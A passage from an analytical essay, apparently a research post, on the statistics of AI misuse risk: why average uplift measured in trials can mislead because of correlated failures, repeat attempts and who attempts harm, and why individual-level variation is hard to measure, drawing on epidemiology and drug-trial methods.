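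The model implies that the improvement in AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to expected damages from the first major attack. The researchers also asked cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, how likely a worm was to cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026. Assuming AI had the ability in question, the median estimate was 41% among experts and 15% among superforecasters. Both were at least three times the same group's estimate for AI without that ability.

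These are order-of-magnitude estimates. Only eight experts and 13 superforecasters answered that question. In the risk model, the top of each 90% range is ten to a hundred times the bottom. When the researchers asked how much damage all such worms would do in a year, even without better AI, the median answers were $15 billion from experts and $10 billion from superforecasters. The historical record since 2009 suggests about $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti found the survey answers implausible. The survey also predates 2026's large gains in AI's ability to write exploits. Halstead and Righetti now find it hard to rule out that a model as capable as Claude Mythos would give hackers the ability they describe if it were released openly and without safeguards.

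An uplift trial could help estimate only the capability term. It could test whether a quarter of moderately skilled hackers succeed, but whether a worm causes $1 billion or $150 billion in damage depends on what happens after the trial's last task, such as how fast companies update their software.

### Users who copy other users

Halstead and Righetti limit their model to the first major attack because that attack's effect on later ones is hard to predict. It might frighten companies into improving their security or inspire copycats.

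Imitation falls between ordinary misuse and contagion. If someone finds a way around a chatbot's safeguards and posts it on a forum, people who otherwise wouldn't have tried it may do so. One misuse then leads to another, but only because someone publicised the method and someone else chose to copy it.

A popular post can produce many copies without starting anything like an epidemic. Suppose 100 people copy a method from one post and none of them passes it on. The counts for each round, 100 and then 0, show that the copying has stopped. The average over all 101 people does not show this. It is 0.99 copies per person, close to the threshold of 1 above which a disease can become an epidemic, but any large chain that starts with one case and has ended gives an average just below 1.

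People may also imitate several others rather than one. In the simulation in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), AI agents on a social network reconsidered whether to share a post each time another account they followed shared it. If an agent shared the post after seeing three others do so, its decision could not be attributed to any one of them. The number of initial sharers needed for a post to spread widely depended strongly on the network and the post's content.

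If people behave in a similar way, ten early misusers might set off a wave of copying when they belong to the same online community but not when they belong to separate ones. In a branching process, each early case has an independent chance of starting an outbreak, so the estimated probability of an outbreak would be the same in both situations.

To estimate a reproduction number (R) for imitation, researchers would first need to show that copying happened. Good evidence would be a distinctive method used only by people who had seen an earlier user's description of it. A sudden cluster of similar misuse isn't enough, because a newly released model can make the same scam easy for everyone in the same week. Researchers would also have to count the misusers whom nobody copied, or they would overestimate R.

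It is harder to find out what the copiers would have done without the published method, since some would have misused the model another way. A developer might be able to estimate this from random differences in when it catches misusers. Suppose its staff review suspicious accounts in random order, and so catch some misusers before they publish their methods and others afterwards. If an average of 2.0 similar cases follow each misuser caught early and 2.6 follow each one caught late, publication led to 0.6 extra cases per misuser. This would estimate R only if the copiers went on to inspire copiers of their own at about the same rate, so the developer would have to track at least one more round of copying. It would also need records from other companies, because someone who reads about a method that worked on one model may try it on another.

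## If uses do not infect one another, when does dispersion change the risk?

The best argument for reporting only the mean is that a government can calculate how much harm to expect without knowing the variance. If people use a model N times and the mean harm per use is μ, expected total harm is Nμ, even if the uses influence one another.

If uses are independent and no single one can do enormous damage, the actual total will usually be close to Nμ as well. The standard deviation of the total is then σ√N, where σ is the standard deviation of harm per use, so it grows more slowly than the total. Suppose each of a million users has an independent 1% chance of causing 100 units of harm, much as in deployment B. The expected total is 1,000,000 units and its standard deviation is 9,950, or about 1% of the expected total. If every user instead caused exactly 1 unit, the total would be exactly 1,000,000,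 and few decisions could depend on the difference.

The condition about enormous damage does matter. If each user instead has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a million units, the mean is still 1 unit per user. But there is a 37% chance that a million users cause no harm at all, and a 26% chance that they cause at least two million units. As a rule, the total stays close to Nμ when the variance divided by the squared mean is much smaller than the number of uses. That ratio is 99 in the first example and about a million in the second. (For some heavy-tailed harms the variance is infinite, and the rule can't be used.)

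Even without such extremes, average uplift can mislead when harms rise and fall together, when attackers try repeatedly, or when AI gives unusual help to the people who attempt harm.

### Failures that many users share

Two uses are correlated if harm from one makes harm from the other more likely than usual, perhaps because both depend on the same safeguard. If every pair of uses has correlation ρ, the variance of total harm is

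Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

The Nσ² is the sum of the separate variances. Each use also forms a pair with N − 1 others, and each pairing adds ρσ² to the total variance. A million uses form almost a trillion pairings, so even a tiny correlation matters. If ρ is 0.0001, the expression in brackets is about 101, and the standard deviation is about ten times what it would be for independent uses. In the example above, it rises from 9,950 to about 100,000 units, or 10% of the expected total.

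A correlation of 0.0001 is too small to detect by comparing a few pairs of users, but slight changes in how well safeguards work from year to year can produce it. If the share of users who cause harm is equally likely to be 0.9% or 1.1% in a given year, the correlation between users is about 0.0001.

Adding more users doesn't average this variation away. With 100 million independent users, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1% of the total, but with ρ at 0.0001 it stays near 10%. Dispersion still matters, because doubling σ doubles the standard deviation of the total, but ρ determines whether the variation cancels out.

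People who use the same model share its knowledge, its mistakes and its safeguards, and a new version can change all three for everyone on the same day. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the US think tank CSIS, describes how this sharing could cause accidents. Thousands of unrelated companies have built the same few models into hiring, lending, healthcare and customer service, so one defect could cause losses at all of them. Ordinary software failed in a similar way in 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world.

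With misuse, the shared failure might be a published method for getting around the safeguards. Suppose people make a million attempts at misuse every year, and each success causes 100 units of harm. In 99 years out of 100, the safeguards hold and 0.5% of attempts succeed. In the other year, someone publishes a method that defeats them, and 50.5% succeed. Mean harm is 1 unit per attempt, as before, but total harm is about 500,000 units in an ordinary year and 50.5 million in the bad year. An evaluator with data from several ordinary years would estimate the mean at half its true value and report a very small standard error, because the standard formula assumes that attempts are independent.

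In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), copies of a small model bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies tended to get the same questions wrong, with an average correlation of 0.70 between their errors. The researchers convert this into an effective number of independent forecasters, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), whose denominator is the bracketed expression in the variance formula. Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and forty to hardly more. By the same formula, a million uses with a correlation of 0.0001 are equivalent to about 9,900 independent ones.

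The 0.70 correlation is far too high for misuse, because these copies all answered the same questions, while misusers want different things and phrase their requests differently. Many of the questions were also about popular misconceptions, which the researchers think may have raised the correlation.

Having several AI companies helps less than one might expect. Begin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.40 between the errors of different models, so ten forecasters spread across models would be worth only about 2.2 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. More accurate models agreed more often, even after the researchers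 accounted for models from the same company. Some of this agreement probably arises because certain wrong answers are more tempting, which would make human test-takers agree too.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These correlations are weaker evidence of similar reasoning than they look, because if two forecasters each give an event a 20% chance and it happens, both make the same error even if they reasoned in completely different ways.

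All three studies measured wrong answers, and models might differ more in how their safeguards fail than in what they get wrong. Shared mistakes can also protect people for a while. If every leading model gives the same bad laboratory advice, all the would-be attackers who rely on it fail, but they may start to succeed at the same time when the next generation of models corrects the mistake.

### Attackers who keep trying

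Dispersion can make a disaster less likely. Suppose everyone in one population has an independent 1% chance of success on each attempt at an attack. In a second population, 1% of people always succeed and the rest never do. If a randomly chosen attacker tries ten times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, in the first population and only 1% in the second.

The expected number of successes is 0.1 in both populations. In the second, the rare attacker who can succeed does so ten times, and nine of those successes do not raise the chance of at least one success. For a given average success rate, any lasting difference between people lowers the chance of at least one success over several tries.

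| Attackers, each trying ten times | Expected successes in either population | Chance of any success if everyone has a 1% chance per try | Chance of any success if 1% always succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 9.6% | 1% |
| 10 | 1 | 63% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 10 | over 99.9% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Dispersion matters most when attackers are few and one success would be a catastrophe, as with an engineered pandemic. It matters much less for ransomware, where thousands of criminals are active and each success adds to the damage. This resembles epidemiologists' finding that outbreaks are more likely to die out when some people infect many more others than most do, except that here one use does not cause another.

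AI could therefore increase the danger by making people more alike. If a model turned the second population into the first, a trial with one attempt per person would find no average uplift, but a lone attacker's chance of succeeding within ten tries would rise from 1% to 9.6%. Something like this could happen if newer models narrow the gap between skilled and unskilled users.

Researchers can look for lasting differences by checking whether people who try more often are more likely to succeed. *The transmission dynamics of human immunodeficiency virus (HIV)* (May and Anderson, 1988) describes a study of 80 people whose spouses had caught HIV from a blood transfusion. Twelve became infected, one of them after a single sexual contact, while 16 remained uninfected after more than 200. The chance of infection had no clear relation to the number of contacts, although it should have risen with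 more contacts if each had carried the same risk. May and Anderson therefore suggested treating the risk as roughly constant per partnership, however long the partnership lasted.

Twelve infections are too few to settle the question, and a similar comparison for AI misuse could hide a real benefit from persistence. People who succeed at once have no reason to try again, so those with many attempts will include a lot of people who find the task hard. Attackers may also learn from their failures or switch to a better model, in which case "never succeeds" may no longer describe them.

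### Who attempts harm

Average uplift counts every participant equally, although most people never attempt serious harm. Let u be the amount by which AI raises a person's chance of success. Let w be the probability that the person makes an attempt, multiplied by how much harm a success would do. The expected harm that AI adds through this person is w × u, and its average over the population is

E[wu] = E[w]E[u] + Cov(w, u),

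where E stands for an average and E[u] is average uplift. The last term, the covariance, is positive if AI gives more help to the people who are likelier to attempt harm or who would do more of it. If attackers come from the group that AI helps most, average uplift understates the risk. If they come from the group it helps least, average uplift overstates it.

The variance of uplift can't distinguish these two cases. Suppose there are two groups of 10,000 people each. One person in the first group and nine in the second will attempt an attack, and all the attacks would be equally severe.

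| | Uplift in first group | Uplift in second group | Average uplift | Standard deviation of uplift | Extra successful attacks expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points | 0 | 1.0 |
| System Y | 20 points | 0 | 10 points | 10 points | 0.2 |
| System Z | 0 | 20 points | 10 points | 10 points | 1.8 |

Systems Y and Z have the same average uplift and the same variance, but Z leads to nine times as many extra attacks. System X, which has no dispersion, falls between them. The covariance can differ from zero only if uplift varies, so a high variance is a warning that the average could be badly wrong, though it doesn't indicate in which direction.

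*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) provides estimates that let us calculate the covariance for one threat, which is individuals or very small groups engineering a virus to cause an epidemic. The report examines how the risk would change if a future AI could coach people in laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

| Group | People | Could make the virus without AI | Could make it with AI | Would try each year, per million |
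|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with a laboratory PhD | 150,000 | 20% | 40% | 0.3 |
| People with a science, engineering or mathematics degree | 20 million | 1% | 11% | 0.03 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% | 1% | 0.01 |

The average gain over all 220 million people is about 1.7 percentage points, but weighting people by how likely they are to try raises it to about 3.3 points. With these figures, average uplift would understate the added risk by nearly half, because the groups that gain more are also more likely to try. A trial that recruited only science graduates would overstate it, since their gain of 10 points is about three times the weighted average.

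The formula above holds w fixed, but AI might also persuade more people to try. Righetti expects attempt rates to double in the two larger groups, which would roughly double the added risk again. An uplift trial can't measure that change in attempt rates.

Righetti's full model also includes the chance of being caught and the chance that the virus spreads. It puts the annual probability of such an epidemic at 0.15% without the AI and about 1% with it, but the 90% interval for the second figure runs from 0.15% to 13%. The medians from a panel of six experts and five superforecasters were 0.1% and 0.6%. Attacks of this kind are so rare that the attempt rates are based mostly on judgement, and the covariance depends directly on those rates.

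For cyberattacks, even the sign of the covariance is unclear. Murray and colleagues modelled nine types of attack and did not find that AI consistently helped either low-level or high-level attackers more. Severity could also matter more than the number of attackers. The well-resourced groups that Anthropic worried about with Mythos 5 are few, but their w may be very large because they could do so much damage.

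Past guesses about who would misuse a technology have been poor. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) recall in *The PPOu Framework* that US government analysts in the 1980s worried that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. Instead, criminals used encryption to avoid detection. An evaluator who had carefully measured how much the code helped Soviet spies would have learned little about the harm that followed.

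### Why variance matters for sexually transmitted infections

With sexually transmitted infections, greater variance in the number of partners directly raises the risk. Brooks-Pollock (2018), in *Urban Maths*, traces this result to a 1986 paper on HIV by Roy Anderson, Graham Medley, Robert May and Anne Johnson. May and Anderson derive it in their 1988 paper.

Suppose half of a population has one new partner a year and the other half has nine, so the mean is 5. People with nine partners are nine times as likely to catch the disease, so they make up 90% of early infections. The average infected person therefore has 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.2 new partners a year. Only infected people can pass the disease on, so R0 depends on this 8.2 rather than the population mean of 5.

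In general, if the number of new partners has mean m and variance σ², the effective number is

m + σ²/m = m(1 + CV²),

where CV, the coefficient of variation, is the standard deviation divided by the mean. In the example σ² is 16, so the effective number is 5 + 16/5 = 8.2. May and Anderson found that CV was typically above 1 in surveys of gay men, which means that variation at least doubled R0.

The increase can be much larger. The software guide *Outbreaks in heterogeneous networks* uses British survey data with a mean of 14.1 partners and a standard deviation of 69.6, so the factor 1 + CV² is about 25. The guide repeats an earlier analysis of whether Zika, which mosquitoes usually carry, could also sustain an outbreak through sex. Even with this correction, it finds a sexually transmitted outbreak unlikely.

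This is a special case of the covariance formula. A person's number of partners determines both how likely they are to catch the disease and how many others they can infect, so w and u are both proportional to that number. σ² appears because the covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance. In the model that Lloyd-Smith and colleagues used for SARS, by contrast, some people are more infectious but everyone is equally likely to catch the disease. The covariance is therefore zero, and variation in infectiousness does not change R0.

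For AI misuse, no single trait like the number of partners determines both the wish to do harm and the benefit from AI. The two may be related, since someone who badly wants to build a weapon will probably spend longer learning to get useful answers from a model. But an evaluator can't use the squared coefficient of variation of uplift as a correction factor, and would need information about w and u for the same kinds of people.

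The formula for infections also requires, according to the guide, the variance in people's underlying rates of contact. If everyone had the same underlying rate, their recorded numbers of partners would still differ by chance, and using the variance in those numbers would overestimate R0. Medley and his colleagues had a more basic problem in 1986. They had no survey of sexual behaviour, so they estimated the distribution from unpublished interviews with AIDS patients in London. Those patients probably had more partners than most people, because people with more partners are more likely to be infected, which is the same fact the formula relies on.

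### When the average is the same but the worst year is not

An insurer has good reason to be risk-averse, which means accepting a somewhat worse average in exchange for less variation. Suppose it has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. Expected claims are $100 million. If the losses are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, and reserves of $130 million will almost always be enough. If all the customers instead depend on one AI model that has a 1% chance of failing for everyone, expected claims are still $100 million, but in a year when the model fails the insurer owes $10 billion.

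Insurers are already worried about this. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* reports that Kevin Kalinich, of the insurance broker Aon, thinks insurers could absorb one $400 million loss, but not thousands of claims that all stem from the same AI provider's mistake. According to CSIS, US state insurance commissioners have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from company policies.

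An insurer cares about the variance of total claims. Dispersion between customers contributes to it, but with a million independent users, even the very unequal harm in deployment B makes the total vary by only about 1%. A risk-averse decision-maker has little reason to care about inequality between users that averages out.

Governments can bear larger financial losses than insurers because they can spread them across taxpayers and over many years. CSIS points out that the US government backs insurance for nuclear accidents and terrorism, and that Britain created a reinsurance pool for terrorism in 1993 after IRA bombings in London. But this works only for financial losses, because a government can't divide a million deaths into a small loss for each citizen.

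Suppose one AI system would cause 10,000 deaths every year, and another has a 1% chance each year of causing a million. Both would cause the same number of deaths on average. Righetti's estimates describe a risk of the second kind. They imply about 14,000 expected deaths a year with the AI, but nearly every year would have no deaths, and an epidemic that took off might kill 2.5 million people.

Arguably, a government should be indifferent between the two systems, because each death is equally bad however many others occur that year. Anyone who strictly prefers the steady toll should also accept a slightly higher one, perhaps 10,500 deaths a year, to avoid the 1% chance of a million. They would be accepting 500 more expected deaths a year to make the number predictable.

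A million deaths in one year would probably do more than a hundred times the damage of 10,000, because hospitals would collapse and people would die of other causes. This is the usual argument for risk aversion, but an evaluator should count those extra deaths, and then the two systems no longer have the same mean. The argument is strongest for disasters from which a society might never recover, where the loss is hard to quantify at all.

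A government that cares only about expected deaths may still prefer the steady toll because it gives a warning. If the authorities notice 10,000 deaths in the first year and withdraw the system, the total is 10,000. The other system will probably cause no deaths for a decade, so nobody withdraws it, and over ten years it has a 9.6% chance of killing a million people. That is about 96,000 expected deaths, even if the authorities withdraw it immediately after the disaster. This advantage disappears if the developer has released the model for anyone to download, because then nobody can withdraw it.

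## Can a trial measure how much uplift varies?

To find out whether a few people get most of the uplift from AI, an evaluator needs to know how much it helped each person, and an ordinary trial can't observe that. If a student grows cells successfully with an AI's help, researchers can measure the student's uplift only if they know whether the same student would have succeeded in the same weeks without it. Contact tracers can measure individual contributions to an outbreak more easily, because a tracer who finds all six people a nurse infected has measured that nurse's contribution. With enough such counts, epidemiologists can estimate k.

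Better records wouldn't solve this. We can count the people the nurse infected because those infections happened, but uplift is the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise. Epidemiologists would face the same problem if they asked how many of the six infections a mask would have prevented.

### What two success rates leave open

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives an example from website design. Users are randomly shown either the old or the new version of a page, and half of each group click on a button. The new version may have made no difference to anyone. Or it may have caused everyone who wouldn't have clicked before to click, and everyone who would have clicked not to. The data fit both possibilities, and testing more users wouldn't show which is true.

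The cell-culture task in the trial by Hong and colleagues has the same problem. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without. In principle there are four kinds of participant: those who would succeed either way, those who would succeed only with AI, those who would succeed only without it (perhaps because it gives them bad advice), and those who would fail either way. The table shows three mixtures that produce exactly these success rates.

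| | AI hinders nobody | Results with and without AI are unrelated | AI hinders as many as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeed either way | 55.3% | 38.0% | 24.1% |
| Succeed only with AI | 13.5% | 30.8% | 44.7% |
| Succeed only without AI | 0% | 17.3% | 31.2% |
| Fail either way | 31.2% | 13.9% | 0% |
| Standard deviation of the individual effect | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.86 |

The outer columns show the limits. The share of people AI helped minus the share it hindered must equal the 13.5-point difference between the success rates. The share hindered can't be below zero, so AI helped at least 13.5% of people. Anyone whom AI hinders fails when using it, and only 31.2% of the AI group failed, so AI hindered at most 31.2% of people and helped at most 44.7%.

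We can calculate the standard deviations from these shares. The individual effect is +1 for someone AI helps, −1 for someone it hinders and 0 for everyone else, so the average squared effect is the share helped plus the share hindered. Subtracting the square of the mean, 0.135² or about 0.018, gives the variance. The variance is 0.135 − 0.018 = 0.117 in the first column and 0.759 − 0.018 = 0.741 in the last, so the standard deviations are 0.34 and 0.86.

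Statisticians call these limits Fréchet–Hoeffding bounds. According to a proof in *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025), they are the tightest possible for yes-or-no results unless researchers know more about the participants. *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024) points out that random assignment doesn't narrow them, because it provides no information about how a person's two results are related. The same paper notes that the true value is at the limits only in extreme cases. It's hard to believe, for example, that AI ruined the work of nearly a third of the participants.

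The middle column is more plausible, but we'd get the same result if AI raised everyone's chances equally. Suppose all participants were identical, each with a 55.3% chance of success without AI and a 68.8% chance with it, and the rest was luck, such as whether a stray bacterium got into the dish. The individual effect would still have a standard deviation of 0.68. Evaluators mostly want to know about lasting differences between people, which are even harder to measure than the individual effect.

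These limits are also calculated as if the two success rates were exact, but the rates come from groups of 77 and 76. Allowing for sampling error, the average difference could be anywhere from about −2 to 29 points, and the failure rate with AI, which sets the maximum share hindered, could be from 21% to 42%. A much larger trial would remove this uncertainty, but it would not narrow the 0% to 31.2% range for the share hindered.

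The uncertainty matters for misuse because an attacker can try both with and without the AI. If the AI misleads them, they can start again with a textbook. The share of people who could succeed in at least one of these ways is 68.8% in the first column and 100% in the last, and we can't tell from the trial which figure is closer to the truth.

The bounds are much tighter when success is rare. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the three core tasks, so apart from sampling error, AI can't have enabled more than 5.2% of people to do so. If nobody can succeed without AI, everyone who succeeds with it does so because of it, so a 10% success rate means AI helped exactly 10% and hindered nobody. Kallus proves that the share hindered can be known exactly only in cases like this, where the result either with or without AI is certain. So for the most difficult tasks, which worry evaluators most, the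 average may already contain nearly everything a yes-or-no result can show about dispersion. But evaluators would need good evidence that the task is impossible without AI. Even if none of 76 controls succeed, the true success rate could still be as high as 4%.

Information about participants can narrow the range too. Suppose a test given before the trial divided people into two halves. In the stronger half, 90% would succeed without AI and 95% with it. In the weaker half, 20.6% would succeed without AI and 42.6% with it. The overall rates are still 55.3% and 68.8%. But AI can hinder at most 5% of the stronger half, because only 5% fail with it, and at most 20.6% of the weaker half, because only 20.6% would have succeeded without it. The maximum across all participants therefore falls from 31.2% to 12.8%.

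Real predictors are weaker than that. The best predictor Hong and colleagues found for cell culture was nonverbal reasoning, which multiplied the odds of success by 1.95 in the control group and by a similar but statistically uncertain amount in the AI group. If those figures are per standard deviation of reasoning ability, they would lower the maximum only to about 28%.

### Testing the same person twice

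Researchers could ask participants how much the AI helped them, but participants also have to guess how they would have done in the other group. Between the second and eighth weeks of Hong and colleagues' trial, people with AI lowered their estimates of how much it helped them, while people without it raised their estimates of how much it would have helped.

A crossover trial does better because it compares each participant with themselves. Half do one task with AI and then a similar task without it, and the other half start without it. This is especially useful for studying experts, who differ so much that two small groups may not be comparable.

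The difficulty is that someone who has learned from an AI how to keep cells alive won't forget it when the researchers take the AI away. In drug trials of this kind, researchers can often wait for the first drug to leave the body, though even that may fail. Munkholm, Winkelbeiner and Homan (2020), in *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults*, explain that antidepressants can take weeks to work and may have effects that outlast the treatment.

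Suppose everyone scores 40 on a test without AI, AI adds 20 points, and practice from the first test adds 10 points to the second. People who use AI only on the first test score 60 and then 50, so their uplift appears to be 10. People who use it only on the second score 40 and then 70, so theirs appears to be 30. The average of 20 is correct, but uplift appears to vary when it's the same for everyone. Researchers can correct for the order if practice helps everyone equally. If some people learn faster than others, or learn more when an AI explains things, the correction leaves errors that look like differences in uplift.

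Luck also adds to the variation in measured uplift. If luck alone gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 14, even if uplift doesn't vary. To separate luck from lasting differences, researchers have to repeat the whole comparison. Each person works twice with AI and twice without, which gives two estimates of that person's uplift. A high first estimate predicts a high second one only if some of the differences between people are lasting. If the luck is independent each time, the covariance between the two estimates equals the variance of uplift.

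Harrell (2018) cites a design with six periods, three for each treatment, in *Viewpoints on Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect and Precision Medicine*. If each period were an eight-week laboratory trial, even four periods would take 32 weeks. By then the participants would no longer be novices and the AI models would be out of date. Repeated crossovers are more practical for tasks that take an afternoon, such as finding flaws in software, because researchers can write many tasks of similar difficulty. But a short task is usually a less realistic test of what an attacker would have to do.

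### Comparing uplift between groups of people

Researchers can also leave the trial as it is and compare average uplift between groups, such as people with more and less laboratory experience. Each group's average is a valid estimate, because random assignment works within groups as well as overall. But the comparison needs many participants. Dividing them into two equal groups leaves half as many people for each estimate, which multiplies each standard error by √2, and subtracting one estimate from the other multiplies it by √2 again. The difference has twice the standard error of the overall average, so estimating it with the same precision takes four times as many participants.

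Mills, Higgins and colleagues (2021) give the same factor of four in *Detecting Heterogeneity of Intervention Effects*, and say that it is larger when the groups are very unequal in size. The factor of four also assumes that the difference between groups is as large as the overall effect. Hong and colleagues planned for about 150 participants to have a 90% chance of detecting an uplift of 21.6 points. Detecting a 21.6-point difference in uplift between two halves of the sample would take about 600 people, and half that difference would take about 2,400. So it isn't surprising that none of their subgroup tests on cell culture found a difference.

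There are also too many possible groups. In a talk reported in the National Academy of Medicine's *Caring for the Individual Patient* (2019), David Kent of Tufts Medical Center pointed out that ten yes-or-no traits define more than 1,000 kinds of patient, and twenty define more than a million. Researchers usually split people by one trait at a time, which can miss large differences. Kent's example was a Danish trial of 1,572 people with heart attacks, who received either clot-dissolving drugs or a procedure to open the blocked artery. When the trial's researchers split patients by age, sex or diabetes, the procedure appeared better for everyone. But when researchers combined several traits into one estimate of each patient's risk of dying, the quarter at highest risk benefited greatly from the procedure and most low-risk patients did slightly worse with it.

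AI evaluators could similarly combine education, laboratory experience and reasoning ability into one prediction of how well a person would do without AI, then check whether uplift varies with that prediction. This requires one comparison instead of a thousand, but it would miss any difference that the prediction doesn't capture, such as a talent for getting good answers out of a chatbot.

Uplift can vary in absolute terms even when it is constant in relative terms. In another of Kent's examples, a lifestyle programme cut the risk of diabetes by about half, whatever a person's starting risk. The relative effect was constant, but halving a high risk prevents more cases than halving a low one. Harrell argues that only variation in relative effects is meaningful, because absolute effects always vary with a person's starting risk. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to know whether a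 drug works differently in different bodies. The absolute effect matters more to an evaluator of misuse, who has to count extra successful attacks.

### Comparing the spread of results

Medical researchers have another method, which doesn't require them to guess which traits matter. They compare how spread out the results are in the treatment and control groups. If AI adds ten points to everyone's test score, the AI group's scores will average ten points higher than the control group's but be equally spread out. If it adds nothing for some people and twenty points for others, the spread will usually change.

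Munkholm and colleagues did this for antidepressants, using 222 trials with 61,144 patients. The spread of symptoms was almost identical with the drug and with a placebo, although many doctors believe that these drugs work well for some people and hardly at all for others. The ratio of the standard deviations was 0.98 for patients' final scores, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.00, and 1.00 for the change in their scores. The researchers concluded that it may be most reasonable to assume that the average effect applies to each patient.

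Other treatments give similar results. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?* covers 208 trials of various treatments and finds that the variance was about 11% lower in the treated groups. Harrell argues that varying effects should make the treated group more variable, and so takes this as evidence against them.

But varying effects can also make a group less variable, as the formula for the variance shows:

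Var(with AI) = Var(without AI) + Var(uplift) + 2 Cov(score without AI, uplift).

The last term is negative if AI helps weaker people more, and it can cancel or outweigh the variance of uplift. Mills and colleagues describe a trial of online therapy for depression that seems to be an example. After four months, the standard deviation of symptom scores was 11.2 with therapy and 13.5 without. The trial had already found that therapy helped severely depressed people most, which narrowed the spread by bringing their scores closer to everyone else's.

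The two spreads would be equal only if the covariance were exactly minus half the variance of uplift. Munkholm and colleagues consider this coincidence unlikely, but research on schizophrenia suggests that it deserves more attention. An earlier analysis of 66 trials, with 17,202 patients, had found that symptoms varied slightly less with antipsychotic drugs than with a placebo, which suggested that the drugs worked about equally well for everyone. McCutcheon, Pillinger and colleagues (2022) reached the opposite conclusion from the same trials in *Reappraising the variability of effects of antipsychotic medication in schizophrenia*. They estimated that patients who improve more on a placebo benefit less from the drug, with a correlation of −0.32. On that basis, the drugs' effect had a mean of 8.6 points on a symptom scale and a standard deviation of 13.5. A quarter of patients gained at least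 17.7 points, and another quarter did worse than they would have on a placebo.

The same calculation shows how much an AI evaluator's estimate of how widely uplift varies would depend on this correlation. Suppose test scores have a standard deviation of 20 points both with and without AI, and average uplift is 10 points. The table uses a correlation of zero and McCutcheon and colleagues' lowest and highest estimates, and assumes that uplift is normally distributed.

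| Correlation between a person's score without AI and their uplift | Standard deviation of uplift | People whose scores AI lowers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| −0.32 | 12.8 points | 22% |
| −0.62 | 24.8 points | 34% |

The trial's data are identical in all three rows. Researchers need the correlation to choose between them, but an ordinary trial can't measure it because no participant has both scores.

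McCutcheon and colleagues had to estimate the correlation between placebo response and drug effect indirectly. One method followed 88 patients who took a placebo for up to six weeks and then switched to a drug. Improvement before the switch measured the placebo response, and improvement afterwards measured the drug's effect. But the symptom score on the day of the switch enters both calculations. If a patient had a good day, the placebo response would look too large and the drug's effect too small. That would produce a negative correlation even if none existed, and this method gave the most extreme estimate, −0.62. Their other methods gave weaker correlations, but the comparison between trials has a similar flaw, because each trial's placebo result also enters its estimate of the drug's effect. The reappraisal provides better evidence that equal spreads prove little than it does of how much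 the drugs' effects vary.

It's also easy to mistake the spread of results for the spread of effects. Howes and Chapman (2024), in *Understanding variability*, imagine two drugs that both improve depression scores by two points more than a placebo on average. Patients' scores have a standard deviation of 4 points in the first drug's trial and 10 in the second. Howes and Chapman calculate that about 7% of patients would gain at least eight points over a placebo from the first drug and 27% from the second, which assumes that the variation in scores is variation in the drugs' effects. If each drug improved everyone's score by exactly two points, nobody would gain eight points from either, however much patients' scores varied.

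In AI trials, the method is also useless for yes-or-no results, because their variance depends only on the success rate. It can mislead if the spread naturally changes with the mean. If AI halves the time everyone takes, a group that averaged 10 hours with a standard deviation of 4 will average 5 hours with a standard deviation of 2, though the proportional benefit is the same for everyone. Mills and colleagues suggest dividing the standard deviation by the mean, which gives 0.4 with or without AI. That works for hours but not for most test scores, which have no meaningful zero.

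Small trials can't measure the spread precisely either. With groups of 77 and 76, the ratio of the standard deviations would have to be above about 1.25 or below 0.8 to be statistically significant. Suppose again that scores have a standard deviation of 20 without AI and that uplift is unrelated to them. Even if uplift had a standard deviation of 15 points, more than its average of 10, the trial would have only about an even chance of detecting the variation. Psychiatrists could pool hundreds of trials that used the same few symptom scales, but AI evaluators have far fewer trials, and nearly every one uses a different task and model.

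### What a model has to assume

A hierarchical model treats each person's uplift as a draw from a distribution, often a normal curve, and uses everyone's results to estimate its mean and standard deviation. It can combine results from several tasks, and it pulls extreme results toward the average, which reduces the risk of mistaking luck for ability. It works well with repeated crossover data.

The model will still produce a standard deviation for uplift from an ordinary trial, but researchers can't estimate the correlation in the table above from the data. They have to assume a value or range of values for it, and the model's result is then close to the corresponding row.

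Assumptions can change even the estimate of an average. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the AI group completed the core tasks 0.79 times as often as the control group, but the trial's hierarchical model estimated the ratio at 1.32, with a 95% interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Only nine people in the whole trial completed the core tasks, so the model's estimate depended mostly on the other results, which generally favoured AI. That estimate may well be better than the raw ratio, but it reverses the direction of the effect. A standard deviation of uplift would be much harder to estimate than an average.

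The assumed shape of the distribution matters most when estimating how many people gain an unusually large amount. If uplift follows a normal distribution with a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation of 12.8, only about one person in 20,000 gains 60 points or more. If the true rate is one in 1,000, a trial of ordinary size will probably include no such person, and researchers could not tell from its data that the assumed distribution is wrong.

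### People too rare to be in the sample

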